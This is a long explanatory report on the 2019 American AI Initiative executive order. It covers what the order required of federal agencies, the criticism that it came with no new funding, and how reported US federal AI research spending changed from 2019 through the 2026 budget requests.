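# The 2019 American AI Initiative and the criticism that it brought no new money

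## What did the 2019 order tell the government to do?

President Donald Trump signed *Executive Order 13859*, "Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", on 11 February 2019. The order launched the American AI Initiative, a government-wide strategy under which federal agencies were to give artificial intelligence (AI) priority in research, data, computing, regulation and training. The administration presented the strategy as the way to keep the United States ahead in AI. Critics said it came with no new funding and few specifics.

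### Events before the order

The Obama administration issued its own AI strategy in October 2016. In *Trump Issues an American AI Initiative That’s Short on Details, Funding*, an analysis for Bloomberg Government, Cornillie traces the policy of opening federal data to AI researchers back at least that far. In 2017 China's government published a national plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Trump's order refers to "strategic competitors" and "adversarial nations" without naming China, but Cornillie read it as the American response to China.

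In May 2018 the White House held a summit on AI with companies and researchers and formed the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence. The American Action Forum, a think tank, reports in its section-by-section reading of the order, *What's in the New Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence?* (2019), that the committee's members come from the Departments of Commerce, Defense and Energy, the National Science Foundation, the National Security Council, the White House budget office and two defence and intelligence research agencies. Federal News Network reported that the committee's first job was to update the 2016 research plan. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy leads the committee and wrote much of the order.

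### What a president can order and what only Congress can fund

An executive order is a written instruction from the President, usually to officials of the executive branch. It has legal force only where it rests on the President's own constitutional powers or on a power that Congress has delegated, according to Richards's *Executive Orders* (2021). A later president can revoke it without anyone's approval. Congress can also make an order difficult or impossible to carry out by removing its funding, according to the American Bar Association's *What Is an Executive Order?*.

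The President cannot control federal spending by executive order alone. Richards cites *San Francisco v. Trump*, in which a federal appeals court held unconstitutional an earlier Trump order withholding grants from "sanctuary" cities. The court reasoned that the Constitution gives the President no spending power and that Congress had not delegated any to him for this purpose. Bradbury, who once headed the Justice Department office that checks draft orders for legality, likewise writes in *Executive Order Drafting and Implementation* that officials must carry out an order within existing appropriations and that the President cannot create new budget authority.

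Federal money for research normally passes through a budget request, an authorisation and an appropriation, and only the appropriation lets an agency spend.

The budget request is the President's yearly proposal to Congress. In late summer or early autumn, agencies send their figures to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that assembles the request. OMB sends back its decisions, which agencies may appeal, and the President must submit the full request by the first Monday in February, for a fiscal year that starts on 1 October. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Federal Budget Process* (2020) calls the budget "only a request", although it often influences what Congress does. Trump told agencies to take AI into account in their fiscal 2020 budgets, but he signed the order a week after the legal deadline for the full request and, under the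 usual timetable, months after agencies had sent OMB their figures.

An authorisation is a law that permits an agency or programme to operate. It may name a sum, but it supplies no money, and Congress may later provide less than that sum or nothing. This holds even where the law calls for "not less than" a stated amount (Saturno 2023, *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process*). Under House rules an executive order does not count as an authorisation unless it derives from a statute.

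An appropriation is a law that allows an agency to commit and pay out money for stated purposes, usually within one year. Agencies may not spend more than it allows.

Trump therefore could not have put new money into the order. He could have told agencies to ask Congress for a specific increase, but the order contains no such instruction.

### The working parts

Section 1 sets out five principles. The United States must:

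- drive technical breakthroughs in AI;
- develop technical standards and lower the barriers to testing and using AI;
- train workers to build and apply it;
- foster public trust while protecting civil liberties and privacy;
- open markets abroad to American AI while keeping critical technology from rivals.

Section 2 of the order gives agencies six objectives: sustain investment in AI research, widen access to federal data and computing, reduce barriers to using AI, ensure that standards protect against malicious attack, provide training, and develop an action plan to protect the American advantage in AI. The Select Committee coordinates the work, and its co-chairs decide which agencies must take part.

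Under section 4, the heads of agencies that perform or fund research and development (R&D) "shall consider AI as an agency R&D priority, as appropriate" to their missions, and must "budget an amount for AI R&D that is appropriate for this prioritization". The section gives no sum, percentage or minimum. The American Action Forum expected this section to attract the most controversy, and observed that it does not mention raising total federal research spending.

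Section 4 requires agencies to report on their AI plans and spending. Each year, after the President's budget request goes to Congress, agency heads must explain to OMB and OSTP how they plan to give AI priority. Within 90 days of receiving their appropriations, they must list the programmes that the priority covers and estimate what they will spend on each. Both reports go through the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development (NITRD) Program, which coordinates federal computing research. As of February 2019, Cornillie noted, the government had not released any estimate of its agencies' annual AI investment, so the reports would add new information, but the first ones could not be compared with an earlier published total.

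The definition of AI in section 9 gives agencies considerable latitude in what they report. The order defines "artificial intelligence" as "the full extent of Federal investments in AI", which is circular, and then gives examples ranging from core techniques to prototypes, adapted applications, data sets, standards and computing infrastructure. Two agencies with identical laboratories could report quite different sums while both following the definition.

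**Data and computing (section 5).** All agencies must review their data and models for material that outside researchers could use, subject to privacy and security protections. OMB must ask the public which federal data sets need better access or quality, look into the obstacles to improving them, and update its guidance on how agencies catalogue data and source code. Some of this work was already under way. The American Action Forum compared the section to the newly signed OPEN Government Data Act, which requires agencies to publish non-sensitive data in machine-readable form by default. Six agencies with powerful computers (the Departments of Defense, Commerce, Energy, and Health and Human Services, plus NASA and the National Science Foundation) must give AI work priority when allocating time on them, but the section provides no additional computers. The Select Committee must also recommend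 ways to make cloud computing easier to use in federally funded AI research.

Section 6 requires OMB to send all agencies a memorandum on how to approach AI in the industries they oversee, including ways to reduce barriers to its use. OMB must first publish a draft for comment. Agencies with regulatory powers must then review those powers and submit an Agency AI Plan showing how they will follow the memorandum. The American Action Forum argued that these requirements would not apply to independent bodies such as the Federal Trade Commission, which it considered the most important regulator of AI, because executive orders do not bind them. Section 6 also requires the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, to produce a plan for federal work on technical standards, identifying which standards the government needs most and which standards bodies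 its agencies should join.

Section 7, on training, requires agencies that award educational grants to consider AI a priority "within existing Federal fellowship and service programs". These include high-school and graduate fellowships, awards for young faculty, scholarships in return for government service, and direct commissions in the armed forces. American citizens get preference where the law allows. The word "existing" means that the section does not promise new programmes.

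**Protection from rivals (section 8).** The national security adviser must organise an action plan to protect the American advantage in AI, under a separate presidential memorandum issued the same day. Officials may classify all or part of the plan.

### Deadlines and verbs

Cornillie counted 11 directives with deadlines of 90 to 180 days. Nine of the deadlines run from the day the order was signed and two from later events.

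| Deadline | Who | What |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days (12 May 2019) | OMB | Publish a notice inviting requests for better federal data and models |
| 90 days | OMB, with the Select Committee | Investigate barriers to access and limits on quality |
| 90 days | Select Committee | Recommend education and workforce measures |
| 120 days (11 June 2019) | OMB | Update guidance on data and source-code inventories |
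| 120 days | National security adviser | Give the President the protection plan |
| 180 days (10 August 2019) | Agencies | Consider ways to improve priority data |
| 180 days | Select Committee | Report to the President on cloud computing |
| 180 days | OMB | Issue the memorandum on regulation |
| 180 days | NIST, for the Commerce Department | Issue the standards plan |
| 180 days after the OMB memorandum | Regulating agencies | Submit Agency AI Plans |
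| 90 days after appropriations, every year | Agencies that fund or perform AI research | List programmes and estimate spending |

The order's instructions vary in how firmly they bind agencies. OMB "shall issue" a memorandum and NIST "shall issue" a plan, both by 11 August 2019, so anyone could check on that date whether the documents existed. By the same date, agencies "shall consider" methods of improving their data, which an agency head could do in one meeting without leaving a record. Many of the softer instructions are also qualified. For example, the six bodies with large computers must favour AI only "to the extent appropriate and consistent with applicable law". Under the research clause, agency heads "shall budget an amount", but they decide what amount is appropriate.

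Section 10 gives no one a right to sue over the order, so nobody outside the government can enforce even its firm instructions. Pressure to comply has to come from the President and the President's staff. The section also leaves OMB's powers over budget proposals unchanged, so an agency that wanted more AI money still had to persuade OMB before the request reached Congress.

Section 10 also makes the whole order "subject to the availability of appropriations". The same sentence appears in other orders, including Joe Biden's later order on AI, excerpted in HackerNoon's *General Provisions in Biden AI Order Safeguard Executive Authority*, and a Trump order on help for tenants during the pandemic, reprinted in Liberty Nation's *Executive Order on Fighting the Spread of COVID-19*. It restates a limit that would apply anyway, so it is poor evidence for either side about how much the administration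 meant to spend.

### Three ways to report 10 million dollars more

Suppose an agency has 100 million dollars a year for research and counts 20 million of it as AI one year and 30 million the next. Under section 4 of the order, it is unclear what that increase means.

| | Total research budget | Counted as AI | Counted as other research | Change in the actual work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 100 million | 20 million | 80 million | |
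| New money | 110 million | 30 million | 80 million | More AI research, no cuts elsewhere |
| Reallocation | 100 million | 30 million | 70 million | More AI research, less of something else |
| Relabelling | 100 million | 30 million | 70 million | None |

New money requires Congress to appropriate 110 million dollars, and it is the only case in which the total grows.

An agency reallocates money when it takes, say, $10 million from materials science and spends it on AI. According to the Congressional Research Service, when Congress has appropriated a lump sum, an agency can generally shift funds between activities within one account without a new law, though it often has to notify the committees concerned. Moving money from one account to another requires statutory permission. Reallocation leaves less for materials science, but it is a real change of policy and may be a sensible one. The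 American Action Forum argued that federal research funding could be at the right level overall and still go to the wrong mix of technologies.

An agency can relabel existing work as AI without new money or permission. For example, it could reclassify a 10-million-dollar project on recognising storms in satellite images from meteorology to AI. The new label may well be accurate, and an honest inventory of federal AI work would include the project, but the scientists would do the same work as before.

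All three would satisfy section 4, which directs agencies to identify the programmes that the AI priority covers but does not require them to say whether the work is new. An agency can also combine them, with perhaps 4 million dollars from Congress, 3 million moved from other research and 3 million from relabelling existing work. The reported rise in AI spending is 10 million dollars in every case. To tell them apart, an outsider would need the agency's total research budget and list of AI programmes for both years, and some assurance that it had used the same definition of AI each time.

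## What did the administration claim, and what did critics object to?

On the day of signing, a senior administration official told journalists that the order included no specific funding, according to *Trump administration unveils order to prioritize and promote AI* (Pamuk, 2019), which also reported that the order called for better tracking of AI research spending. The administration and its critics therefore agreed that there was no new money, but disagreed about whether the initiative could achieve much without it and who should have provided it. Several critics also had objections unrelated to funding.

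### The administration's case

In the order, Trump declares that the United States "is the world leader" in AI research, development and deployment, but he gives no measure of that lead. He calls keeping it "of paramount importance" to the economy and national security. *Accelerating America's Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, a White House statement from the same day, warns that as other countries innovate faster, Americans cannot "presume that our leadership is guaranteed". It proposes to "focus the resources of the Federal government" on AI. It also promises to maintain the country's "strong, long-term emphasis" on fundamental research, a promise the administration could keep without increasing funding.

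Michael Kratsios, the president's deputy assistant for technology policy, made the case for the initiative in a *Wired* article, excerpted in the White House's *Why the U.S. Needs a Strategy for AI* (2019). He recalled a 1964 federal commission that studied fears about automation, and credited the leaders of that time with foreseeing prosperity if the country met the challenge. He wanted the government to act early again so that AI "generates excitement, rather than uncertainty". *Assessing Trump's artificial intelligence executive order*, by Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, quotes a more practical passage in which Kratsios promised that agencies would identify high-priority data, improve its quality and allocate computing resources to AI research. Agencies could do some of this without a new appropriation, and West agreed that better access to government data would help researchers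 train AI systems.

Most critics accepted that the United States was ahead, but West was less sure. He cited a 2018 report from Tsinghua University in Beijing that ranked China first in the world in AI papers, including highly cited ones, and ahead of the United States in AI patents. The United States did better on skilled workers, with 13.9 percent of the world's AI talent to China's 8.9 percent, according to Texas Public Radio's *President Trump Signs Order To Spur Artificial Intelligence* (2019).

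### Objections about money

Amir Husain, chief executive of the AI company SparkCognition, asked Cornillie, "What exactly is the strategy?" He added that there was "not a mention of a single cent in new funding".

West welcomed several of the order's steps, but wrote that without additional funding for research, training and infrastructure the initiative "likely will fall flat". He pointed to the administration's effort against the opioid crisis, which he thought had begun with fanfare and had little impact. He also doubted that agencies would cooperate, since they have incentives to pursue their own plans rather than those of the White House or OMB. He found that agencies outside defence and intelligence had few staff with AI skills and little money for bringing AI into government. If he was right, telling agencies to prioritise AI would have the least effect at civilian agencies, which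 had few such staff and little money to redirect.

In *Trump calls for investment in artificial intelligence*, O'Brien (2019) reported for the Associated Press that the lack of funding details troubled Erik Brynjolfsson, a management professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Brynjolfsson said that American research infrastructure led the world but that other countries, especially China, were investing much more aggressively and closing the gap.

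Daniel Castro, director of the Center for Data Innovation, a policy group, welcomed the order and said it would help the country keep pace with China. But he argued that to be "transformative" the initiative would have to "do more than reprogram existing funds", and he wanted the administration to ask Congress for significant funding increases.

Paul Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, saw a risk in reallocating funds. In CNAS's *White House AI Executive Order and DoD AI Strategy* (2019), he credited the order with bringing national attention to AI but warned that "cannibalizing other science funding" would harm American competitiveness in the long run.

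In *Trump's Artificial Intelligence Initiative Needs to Show Us the Money* (Vanian, 2019), Tae Wan Kim, who teaches business ethics at Carnegie Mellon University, said that a specific sum in a government plan helps researchers judge whether grants may become available. Jamie Nafziger, a technology lawyer, told The Washington Times (2019) that funding and access to data may be what the field needs most. She thought data was getting harder to access as states passed their own privacy laws in the absence of a federal one.

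A national strategy without a budget was not unusual. Texas Public Radio counted 18 countries with AI strategies by the end of 2018, and only half had promised funding. Among those that had, Vanian names France, with nearly $1.85 billion by 2022, and the United Kingdom, with $1.3 billion over several years.

### The comparison with China

West wrote that the American government "invests only $1.1 billion" in unclassified AI, far below "the $150 billion being committed by China over the next decade". The two figures measure different things, and neither is comparable with the best later estimate of what the Chinese government spent.

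| Figure | What it measures | Year |
|---|---|---|
| $1.1 billion | Unclassified US government investment in AI-related technology | 2015 |
| $150 billion | Target for the annual revenue of China's AI industry | 2030 |
| $2.0 to 8.4 billion | Estimated Chinese public spending on AI research and development, including defence | 2018 |

West took the American figure from congressional testimony by Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI. Written testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee gives the same sum and attributes it to the government's research plan, which counted only 2015. The figure was more than three years old when West used it.

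The Chinese figure was a target for industry revenue, not a spending pledge. According to Caixin Global's *China Outlines Ambitions to Become World Leader in AI by 2025* (2017), the government's plan called for an AI industry with annual revenue of more than 1 trillion yuan (about $145 billion at 6.9 yuan to the dollar) by 2030. The OECD's *National New Generation AI Plan* also describes 1 trillion yuan as the size of the industry. Revenue includes what customers pay AI companies, so China could reach the target with little state spending or miss it despite spending a great deal.

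RealClearPolicy's *America Needs an AI Strategy. Just Ask Google* (2018) had made the same mistake before West, describing the $150 billion as "focused-research spending and military applications". But Vanian reported the figure correctly on the day of the order, and so did Texas Public Radio, in an article that drew on an interview with West. In March 2026, INP-WealthPK (2026) reported that, according to China's industry minister, the core AI industry had exceeded 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025. If the minister counted the industry as the planners did, China passed the target five years early, but the figure does not measure state spending.

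In February 2019, nobody outside China knew how much its national and local governments were spending on AI in total. A few days before the order, CNAS (2019) put the amount "clearly in the tens of billions of dollars." An Axios story in Business Insider's *President Trump orders all hands on deck to keep the US ahead* reported that Shanghai and Tianjin alone had committed about $15 billion each. That September, Colvin, Babou and colleagues (2019) cautioned in *A Tentative Framework for Examining U.S. and Chinese Expenditures* that it was unclear how much of the announced money was being spent, or who was providing it.

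In December 2019, Acharya and Arnold (2019) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) used Chinese budget records to estimate public spending on AI research in *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*. They began with the finance ministry's totals for civilian research in 2018. To estimate AI's share, they looked at two large programmes for which they had project descriptions. Grants from the main science foundation suggested 1 to 3 percent for basic research, and calls for proposals in a programme of applied projects suggested 3 to 10 percent for applied research and development. They applied those shares to all civilian research. They had no budget for military research, so they treated the ministry's unexplained science spending as a ceiling on it and assumed that AI took a similar share.

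Acharya and Arnold estimated Chinese spending at $2.0 to 8.4 billion, but they rated the estimate "very low certainty" and asked readers to treat it only as an order of magnitude. They were more confident that China was not spending tens of billions a year, and they thought its spending was of the same order as planned American spending for fiscal 2020.

Acharya and Arnold left out government-backed venture funds, which invest in companies and mostly do not pay for research. They estimated that, on generous assumptions, those funds could have put another $2 to 8 billion into AI businesses in 2018, but thought the real amount was probably lower. They also warned that announced totals were misleading, because by late 2018 China's funds had raised no more than a third of what they had advertised.

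Spread evenly over the decade, West's $150 billion comes to $15 billion a year, about 14 times his American figure. CSET's estimates range from less than twice to less than eight times the American figure. This comparison is still imperfect, because CSET's estimates include Chinese defence research, while the American figure is older and leaves out classified work. CSET's lower estimates weaken the most alarming argument for new money, but they don't affect the complaint that the order provided none, which Husain and Castro made without using West's $150 billion figure.

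### Objections about missing detail

Kate Crawford, co-director of New York University's AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, told O'Brien that the order took some steps in the right direction but was too light on details. Without a detailed plan, she said, AI policy is "going to run off the road". She welcomed the intention to speed up research and to regulate AI separately in each industry, but wanted the administration to take the ethical problems seriously.

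Cornillie noted that the order set no long-term milestones for judging success. Most of its deadlines were for memoranda, plans and reports, and agencies could have met them all without improving American AI research. He also found that some directives restated existing policy. For example, the order gave agencies 180 days to align their work on shared data with a goal the administration had already adopted, "leveraging data as a strategic asset". He still thought this was good policy.

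According to Vanian, the White House promised more information over the following six months, which matches the order's deadlines. Kara Frederick, also of CNAS, called the order "slim on the details, but that's okay", because she valued it as a signal of where the country should invest.

### Objections about misuse, workers and foreign talent

Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, is often listed among the order's critics, but he did not object to its funding. His office's statement, *Sen. Warner on Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2019), applauded the plan to open federal data to outsiders, which he had proposed the previous summer. He worried mainly that a "laissez-faire approach" would repeat the mistake of treating digital technologies as "inherently positive forces". He wanted the government to think harder about misuse and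 to protect competition, since AI might produce winner-take-all markets. He also found little guidance in the order on how to respond to malicious uses of AI, and nothing about American companies whose work in adversary countries undermines civil liberties.

Warner said that the order treated the effects of AI on workers "almost as an after-thought" because it left retraining to existing federal programmes. This was the closest he came to the argument about money, since new programmes would have cost something, but he did not ask for any sum. Bradford Newman, a lawyer campaigning for a new AI regulator, also told O'Brien that the plan did too little for people who might lose their jobs, and Kim wanted at least a high-level plan for them.

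Castro asked for "light-touch regulation" without "roadblocks or speed bumps", while Warner thought the administration was already regulating too lightly.

Another Democrat, Senator Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, supported the order. In a statement from his office, *Heinrich Statement On The American Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2019), he welcomed "the administration's announcement to invest more" in AI research, although the order guaranteed no increase. He also announced a Senate AI Caucus with Rob Portman, a Republican from Ohio.

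Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, objected to the idea of "American AI". In JURIST's *President Trump and the Myth of American AI*, published in March 2019, he wrote that AI is a set of techniques, and that machine learning arguably owed its revival to French and Canadian scientists. He thought talk of an AI race encouraged bad policy, such as a Commerce Department proposal to restrict exports of machine learning. He also criticised the order's preference for American citizens in training programmes, saying that every serious engineering department he knew of relied on people from abroad.

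### What defenders valued

Gregory C. Allen, an adjunct fellow at CNAS, told Axios that he read the order as requiring agencies to tell the White House exactly how they would make AI a priority and what resources they needed. Agencies did have to report their plans and list the programmes they were already funding, but no clause required them to say how much more they needed. Allen also told CNAS that the order made AI a formal priority in the fiscal 2020 budget request, and that "effective follow up and follow through" would be critical.

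Steve Harris, a senior vice president at the government contractor Dell EMC Federal, told Cornillie that funding was critical, but so was giving chief information officers and programme managers a mandate to invest. For every agency making progress on AI, he said, there were others that "don't feel empowered". An order can provide that mandate without Congress, because managers who already have a budget can cite it when choosing what to buy. Harris's company sold technology to those managers, so he had an interest in them buying more, much as Husain had an interest in federal money for AI.

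The software industry's trade association, BSA, praised the order's attention to federal research, data and training, according to CIO Dive. The Council on Competitiveness (2019) also applauded the order, as did leading Republicans, including Roger Wicker, who chaired the committee responsible for the National Science Foundation and NIST. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Wicker Statement on President Trump's Artificial Intelligence Executive Order*, his office credited the order with "boosting investment." Like Heinrich, he was praising an increase that depended on later budgets.

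### Who was responsible for the money?

When Axios asked how the government would pay for the initiative, a senior official replied that funding was Congress's responsibility. O'Brien reported the same answer.

This was legally correct, and Calo agreed. He wrote that the National Science Foundation and similar agencies could steer some of their funds towards AI, but that any significant investment would have to come from Congress. But he concluded that if the President could not provide the money, the order was "mostly rhetoric", useful mainly as a reminder that "the ball is in Congress' court".

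Castro had asked the administration to request more money, not to appropriate it, so the official's reply did not answer him. Trump had told agencies to "budget an amount" for AI research and to consider the new priority when they prepared their proposals. He had therefore accepted that the executive branch would help decide the sum before Congress voted.

William Carter, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, offered a different rebuttal, telling Axios that the White House could move existing money around, and that if it could find $5 billion for a border wall, it should be able to find "a few billion" for AI. This argument is weaker than Castro's because the law limits such transfers and they would take money from other work, which Scharre had warned against in the case of science.

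The American Action Forum thought the process could become contentious if agencies demanded more resources to meet the order's goals, because the White House and Congress would then have to make hard decisions. Later in February, CNAS's *The White House and Defense Department unveiled AI strategies. Now what?* (2019) urged lawmakers to provide the resources and called for financial support from the White House and the Pentagon.

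Some members of Congress soon proposed funding for AI. In April, Dan Lipinski, a Democrat from Illinois, and Tom Reed, a Republican from New York, introduced a House bill for $1.6 billion over ten years, according to Suburban Chicagoland's *Lipinski Introduces Bipartisan Legislation to Bolster U.S. Leadership in AI Research* (2019). In May, Heinrich and Portman, with Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, proposed about $2.2 billion over five years. This included $1.5 billion for the Energy Department, $100 million a year for the National Science Foundation and $40 million a year for NIST, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers Propose $2.2 Billion to Advance AI Over the Next Five Years* (2019).

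Heinrich credited the administration with making AI a national priority and said his bill would supply the resources and coordination to go with it. He also said, "We will never compete with China from a federal spending level." Both bills were authorisations, so even if they had passed, Congress would still have had to appropriate the money.

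## Did federal money for AI research follow?

When Trump signed the order, the government had published no total for AI research funding to serve as a baseline. A partial figure came in March 2019 with the fiscal 2020 budget request. Cornillie's *Finding Artificial Intelligence Money in the Fiscal 2020 Budget* reported that civilian agencies, led by four large funders of research, were requesting more than $850 million for AI research.

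### The first count

The National Science and Technology Council's *NITRD Supplement to the President's FY2020 Budget* gave a fuller count in September 2019. It lists $973.5 million in requests for non-defence AI research, broken down by agency, and cites the executive order as the reason for the count.

NITRD already sorted federal computing research into ten categories. It added one for AI and had agencies identify the AI work in the other ten. For example, general research on machine vision belongs in the AI category, while research on robots that use machine vision belongs under robotics but can still count toward the AI total. Agencies requested $654.4 million in the AI category and $319.1 million for AI work in the other categories. The National Science Foundation (NSF) accounted for half of the total. NITRD left out the Defense Department's figures because they were not public.

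Federal News Network made an unsound comparison when it reported that the total was nearly double what the government had spent three years earlier. The earlier figure, about $1 billion for 2016, included the Defense Department, and the National Science and Technology Council warned that the new total was "not comparable to any prior-year reports". Anthony Robbins, a vice president at the chipmaker Nvidia, told Federal News Network that the spending settled industry's fear of an unfunded mandate, though he called a billion dollars "not nearly enough". But the total did not separate new work from work that agencies were already doing, so it could not settle that fear.

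The AI category is more useful for judging growth because agencies also supplied 2019 figures for it. The table compares their expected spending that year with the administration's request for 2020.

| Millions of dollars | AI category, 2019 | AI category, 2020 request | All computing research, 2019 | All computing research, 2020 request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Department (excluding its nuclear weapons agency) | 72.5 | 108.0 | 875.3 | 935.9 |
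| NSF | 239.9 | 245.6 | 1,389.9 | 1,299.5 |
| NIST | 12.9 | 20.3 | 159.8 | 167.2 |
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | 236.7 | 202.5 | 1,352.3 | 1,156.8 |
| All agencies | 644.2 | 654.4 | 5,700.5 | 5,505.8 |

The administration asked for 1.6 percent more in the AI category and 3.4 percent less for computing research as a whole. It proposed cutting every category at NSF except AI. According to the National Science and Technology Council, NIH gave AI a higher priority, but the request would have cut NIH's AI category by 14 percent, the same proportion as its computing research overall. Most of the growth would have been at the Energy Department, and the cut at NIH would have nearly cancelled it out.

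### AI in a shrinking science budget

Eddie Bernice Johnson, the Texas Democrat who chaired the House Science Committee, objected to the fiscal 2020 budget request the day it came out. In *Chairwoman Johnson Statement on Trump's FY 2020 Budget Request* (House Science Committee Democrats, 2019), she said the request would cut NSF by 12 percent and NIST by 31 percent, and called it "simply absurd". Both agencies had central roles in the American AI Initiative.

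The next budget request sought much more money for AI. In February 2020 the White House promised to double funding for non-defence AI research by 2022. It proposed more than $830 million for AI at NSF, over 70 percent more than in its previous request, and $125 million for AI at the Energy Department's Office of Science, an increase of $54 million. NITRD's *AI R&D Investments Dashboard* puts the total non-defence AI request for fiscal 2021 at $1.5 billion.

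The administration said that total federal research funding would grow by 6 percent, to $142.2 billion. Johnson called this "a creative use of math" at a hearing that month, printed in the House Science Committee's *A Review of the Administration's Federal Research and Development Budget Proposal* (2021). The 6 percent was an increase over the administration's own request for 2020, which Congress had rejected in favour of higher spending. She said the new request was a cut of 9 percent from what Congress had actually provided. The two percentages would both be right if Congress had provided about $156 billion for 2020 and the administration had asked for about $134 billion.

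Johnson supported the increases for AI and quantum science at NSF, but said that cuts to the agency's other research and to education would more than offset them, shrinking its budget by 6.5 percent. Scharre had warned against such a reallocation a year earlier. Frank Lucas, the committee's senior Republican, defended the request as a bold choice of priorities and reminded members that this was "just the start of the budget process".

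Congress had already given AI more than the administration sought. According to NITRD, the $1.5 billion request for 2021 was 54.3 percent above the 2020 request but 34.4 percent above the amount enacted for 2020. The enacted amount must therefore have been about $1.12 billion, some 15 percent more than the administration had requested. Part of the difference may be AI work that agencies identified in the meantime. Still, in the first budget after the order, the administration proposed giving AI a larger share of a smaller research budget, and Congress enlarged that budget.

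### The totals after 2020

On paper, AI research spending roughly tripled within three years of the first count.

| Fiscal year | Type of figure | Millions of dollars | Defense Department bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Requested | 973.5 | Left out |
| 2020 | Enacted | About 1,118 (calculated) | Left out |
| 2021 | Requested | 1,502.5 | Left out |
| 2022 | Actual | 2,914.1 | Included |
| 2023 | Actual | 3,121.9 | Included |
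| 2024 | Enacted | 2,977.5 | Included |
| 2025 | Requested | 3,316.1 | Included |

The last column accounts for part of the rise. NITRD still describes the series as "nondefense", but the agency tables in the National Science and Technology Council's *NITRD and NAIIO Supplement to the President's FY2025 Budget* (2024) include the armed services and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). Defense Department bodies spent $650.9 million of the 2023 total. Without them, the total fell 8 percent, from $2,471 million in 2023 to $2,263 million in 2024, and the request for 2025 was $2,640 million.

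NIH's figures are harder to interpret. Its AI total rose from $202.5 million in the 2020 request to $1,071.9 million in 2023, but $775.3 million of the 2023 total was in categories where NIH had listed no AI in 2020. One of those categories, research on large-scale data, itself grew from $26.8 million to $1,332.5 million over the same period. Some of the AI increase must be real, since medical research took up machine learning quickly in those years. But AI funding rose from zero in eleven categories at once, two of them new or redrawn, which suggests that NIH also changed how it counted.

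Federal spending on civilian AI research more than doubled, from about $1.1 billion in 2020 to $2.5 billion in 2023, if all the AI work that NIH reported in those categories was new. If none of it was new, the comparable 2023 figure is about $1.7 billion, an increase of about half. Relabelling at NIH therefore can't explain all of the growth, though other agencies may also have changed how they counted.

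Whether spending doubled by 2022, as promised, also depends on how much of NIH's newly listed AI work is counted. The White House used the first count, rounded to $1 billion, as its benchmark, so the target was about $2 billion. Spending passed the target if all of the NIH work counts, but without that work it was still short in 2023. Trump left office in January 2021, and Joe Biden's administration and Congress set the later budgets.

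NSF's figures are a better measure of the trend because the agency reported AI work across all the categories from the start. The administration requested $487.6 million for NSF's AI research in 2020. NSF spent $773.0 million in 2023 but received $602.6 million for 2024, 22 percent less.

### The Pentagon's sudden growth

The Defense Department's research budget requests give the clearest reason for caution about relabelling. Cornillie searched them for the terms "artificial intelligence", "machine learning", "deep learning", "neural network" and "predictive analytics". He found 123 budget activities worth $1.4 billion in the fiscal 2019 request and 346 worth $4 billion in the 2020 request.

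He could trace about $1 billion of the $4 billion to 92 new activities, including $209 million for the Joint AI Center, the Pentagon's new coordinating office. If the older activities had kept the same budgets and descriptions, the total would have been about $2.4 billion. The remaining $1.6 billion came from older activities whose budgets had grown or whose descriptions had gained one of the five terms.

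Cornillie also found that more than 70 of the 254 activities carried over from the previous year had no recognisable AI component in the 2019 request but included AI in their 2020 descriptions. He suggested that this might be "AI-washing", with officials exaggerating the AI in their programmes or rebranding old projects to benefit from the government-wide push. He also allowed that researchers might simply have been adding machine learning to existing analytical tools. A keyword search cannot distinguish between these explanations, and the total could include the whole budget of an activity with only a small AI component.

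The choice of keywords matters just as much. When Cornillie added "autonomy" and "autonomous", the 2020 figure rose from $4 billion to more than $7.9 billion. That September, Kratsios said that military spending on AI was approaching $1 billion, according to Federal News Network. The highest and lowest of these estimates differ by a factor of about eight for roughly the same period, so the Pentagon's figures can support very different claims about growth.

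### What Congress put into law

The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 became law in January 2021 as part of the annual defence bill. It directs the main civilian research agencies to support AI research but, like the two AI bills of 2019, it is an authorisation and supplies no money.

The Act's most lasting contribution was to require OSTP to report AI spending to Congress with each year's budget request, covering the previous, current and coming years. Before the Act, a later president could have ended NITRD's count by revoking the executive order, but ending it now takes another act of Congress. The law does not stop agencies from changing what they report as AI.

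OSTP must also report separately on the National AI Research Institutes, research centres that NSF leads and several other agencies help to fund. NSF had listed them among its planned programmes in September 2019, more than a year before the Act. According to NITRD, agencies spent $77.9 million on them in 2022 and $118.5 million in 2023, but the amount enacted for 2024 was $69 million. The institutes make up a small part of the total, but they are one of the few parts that outsiders can follow by name.

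### The $32 billion target

Two months after the Act became law, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body that Congress had created, proposed doubling non-defence AI research funding every year. Funding would reach $16 billion in fiscal 2025 and $32 billion in fiscal 2026, according to the Center for Strategic and International Studies' *Innovation Lightbulb*. That plan would have meant spending about $4 billion in 2023 and $8 billion in 2024. Actual spending, excluding the Defense Department's bodies, was $2.5 billion in 2023 and $2.3 billion in 2024.

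CSIS says the government "invested" $3.3 billion of non-defence money in 2025, about a fifth of that year's target. Even this figure is too high, because it matches the Biden administration's total request, which included Defense Department bodies. The request for civilian agencies was $2.6 billion, about a sixth of the target.

CSIS argues that the $32 billion target is still relevant even though private investment in AI in the United States exceeded $109 billion in 2024. It reasons that companies concentrate on late-stage research and products, while public money supports early ideas whose benefits no single firm can capture. Its examples include cybersecurity, privacy and interpretability, the study of how AI models arrive at their outputs. This is a good argument for public funding, but it does not show that $32 billion was the right amount. CSIS also concedes that the target may no longer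 be feasible.

### The 2026 and 2027 requests

After Trump returned to office in 2025, his administration again proposed deep cuts to science. Kratsios, by then director of OSTP, defended the proposals before a House subcommittee in January 2026. According to Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2026), he said that even as the administration tried to "right size the budget", AI was "the one area where we have kept a consistent amount" of proposed funding.

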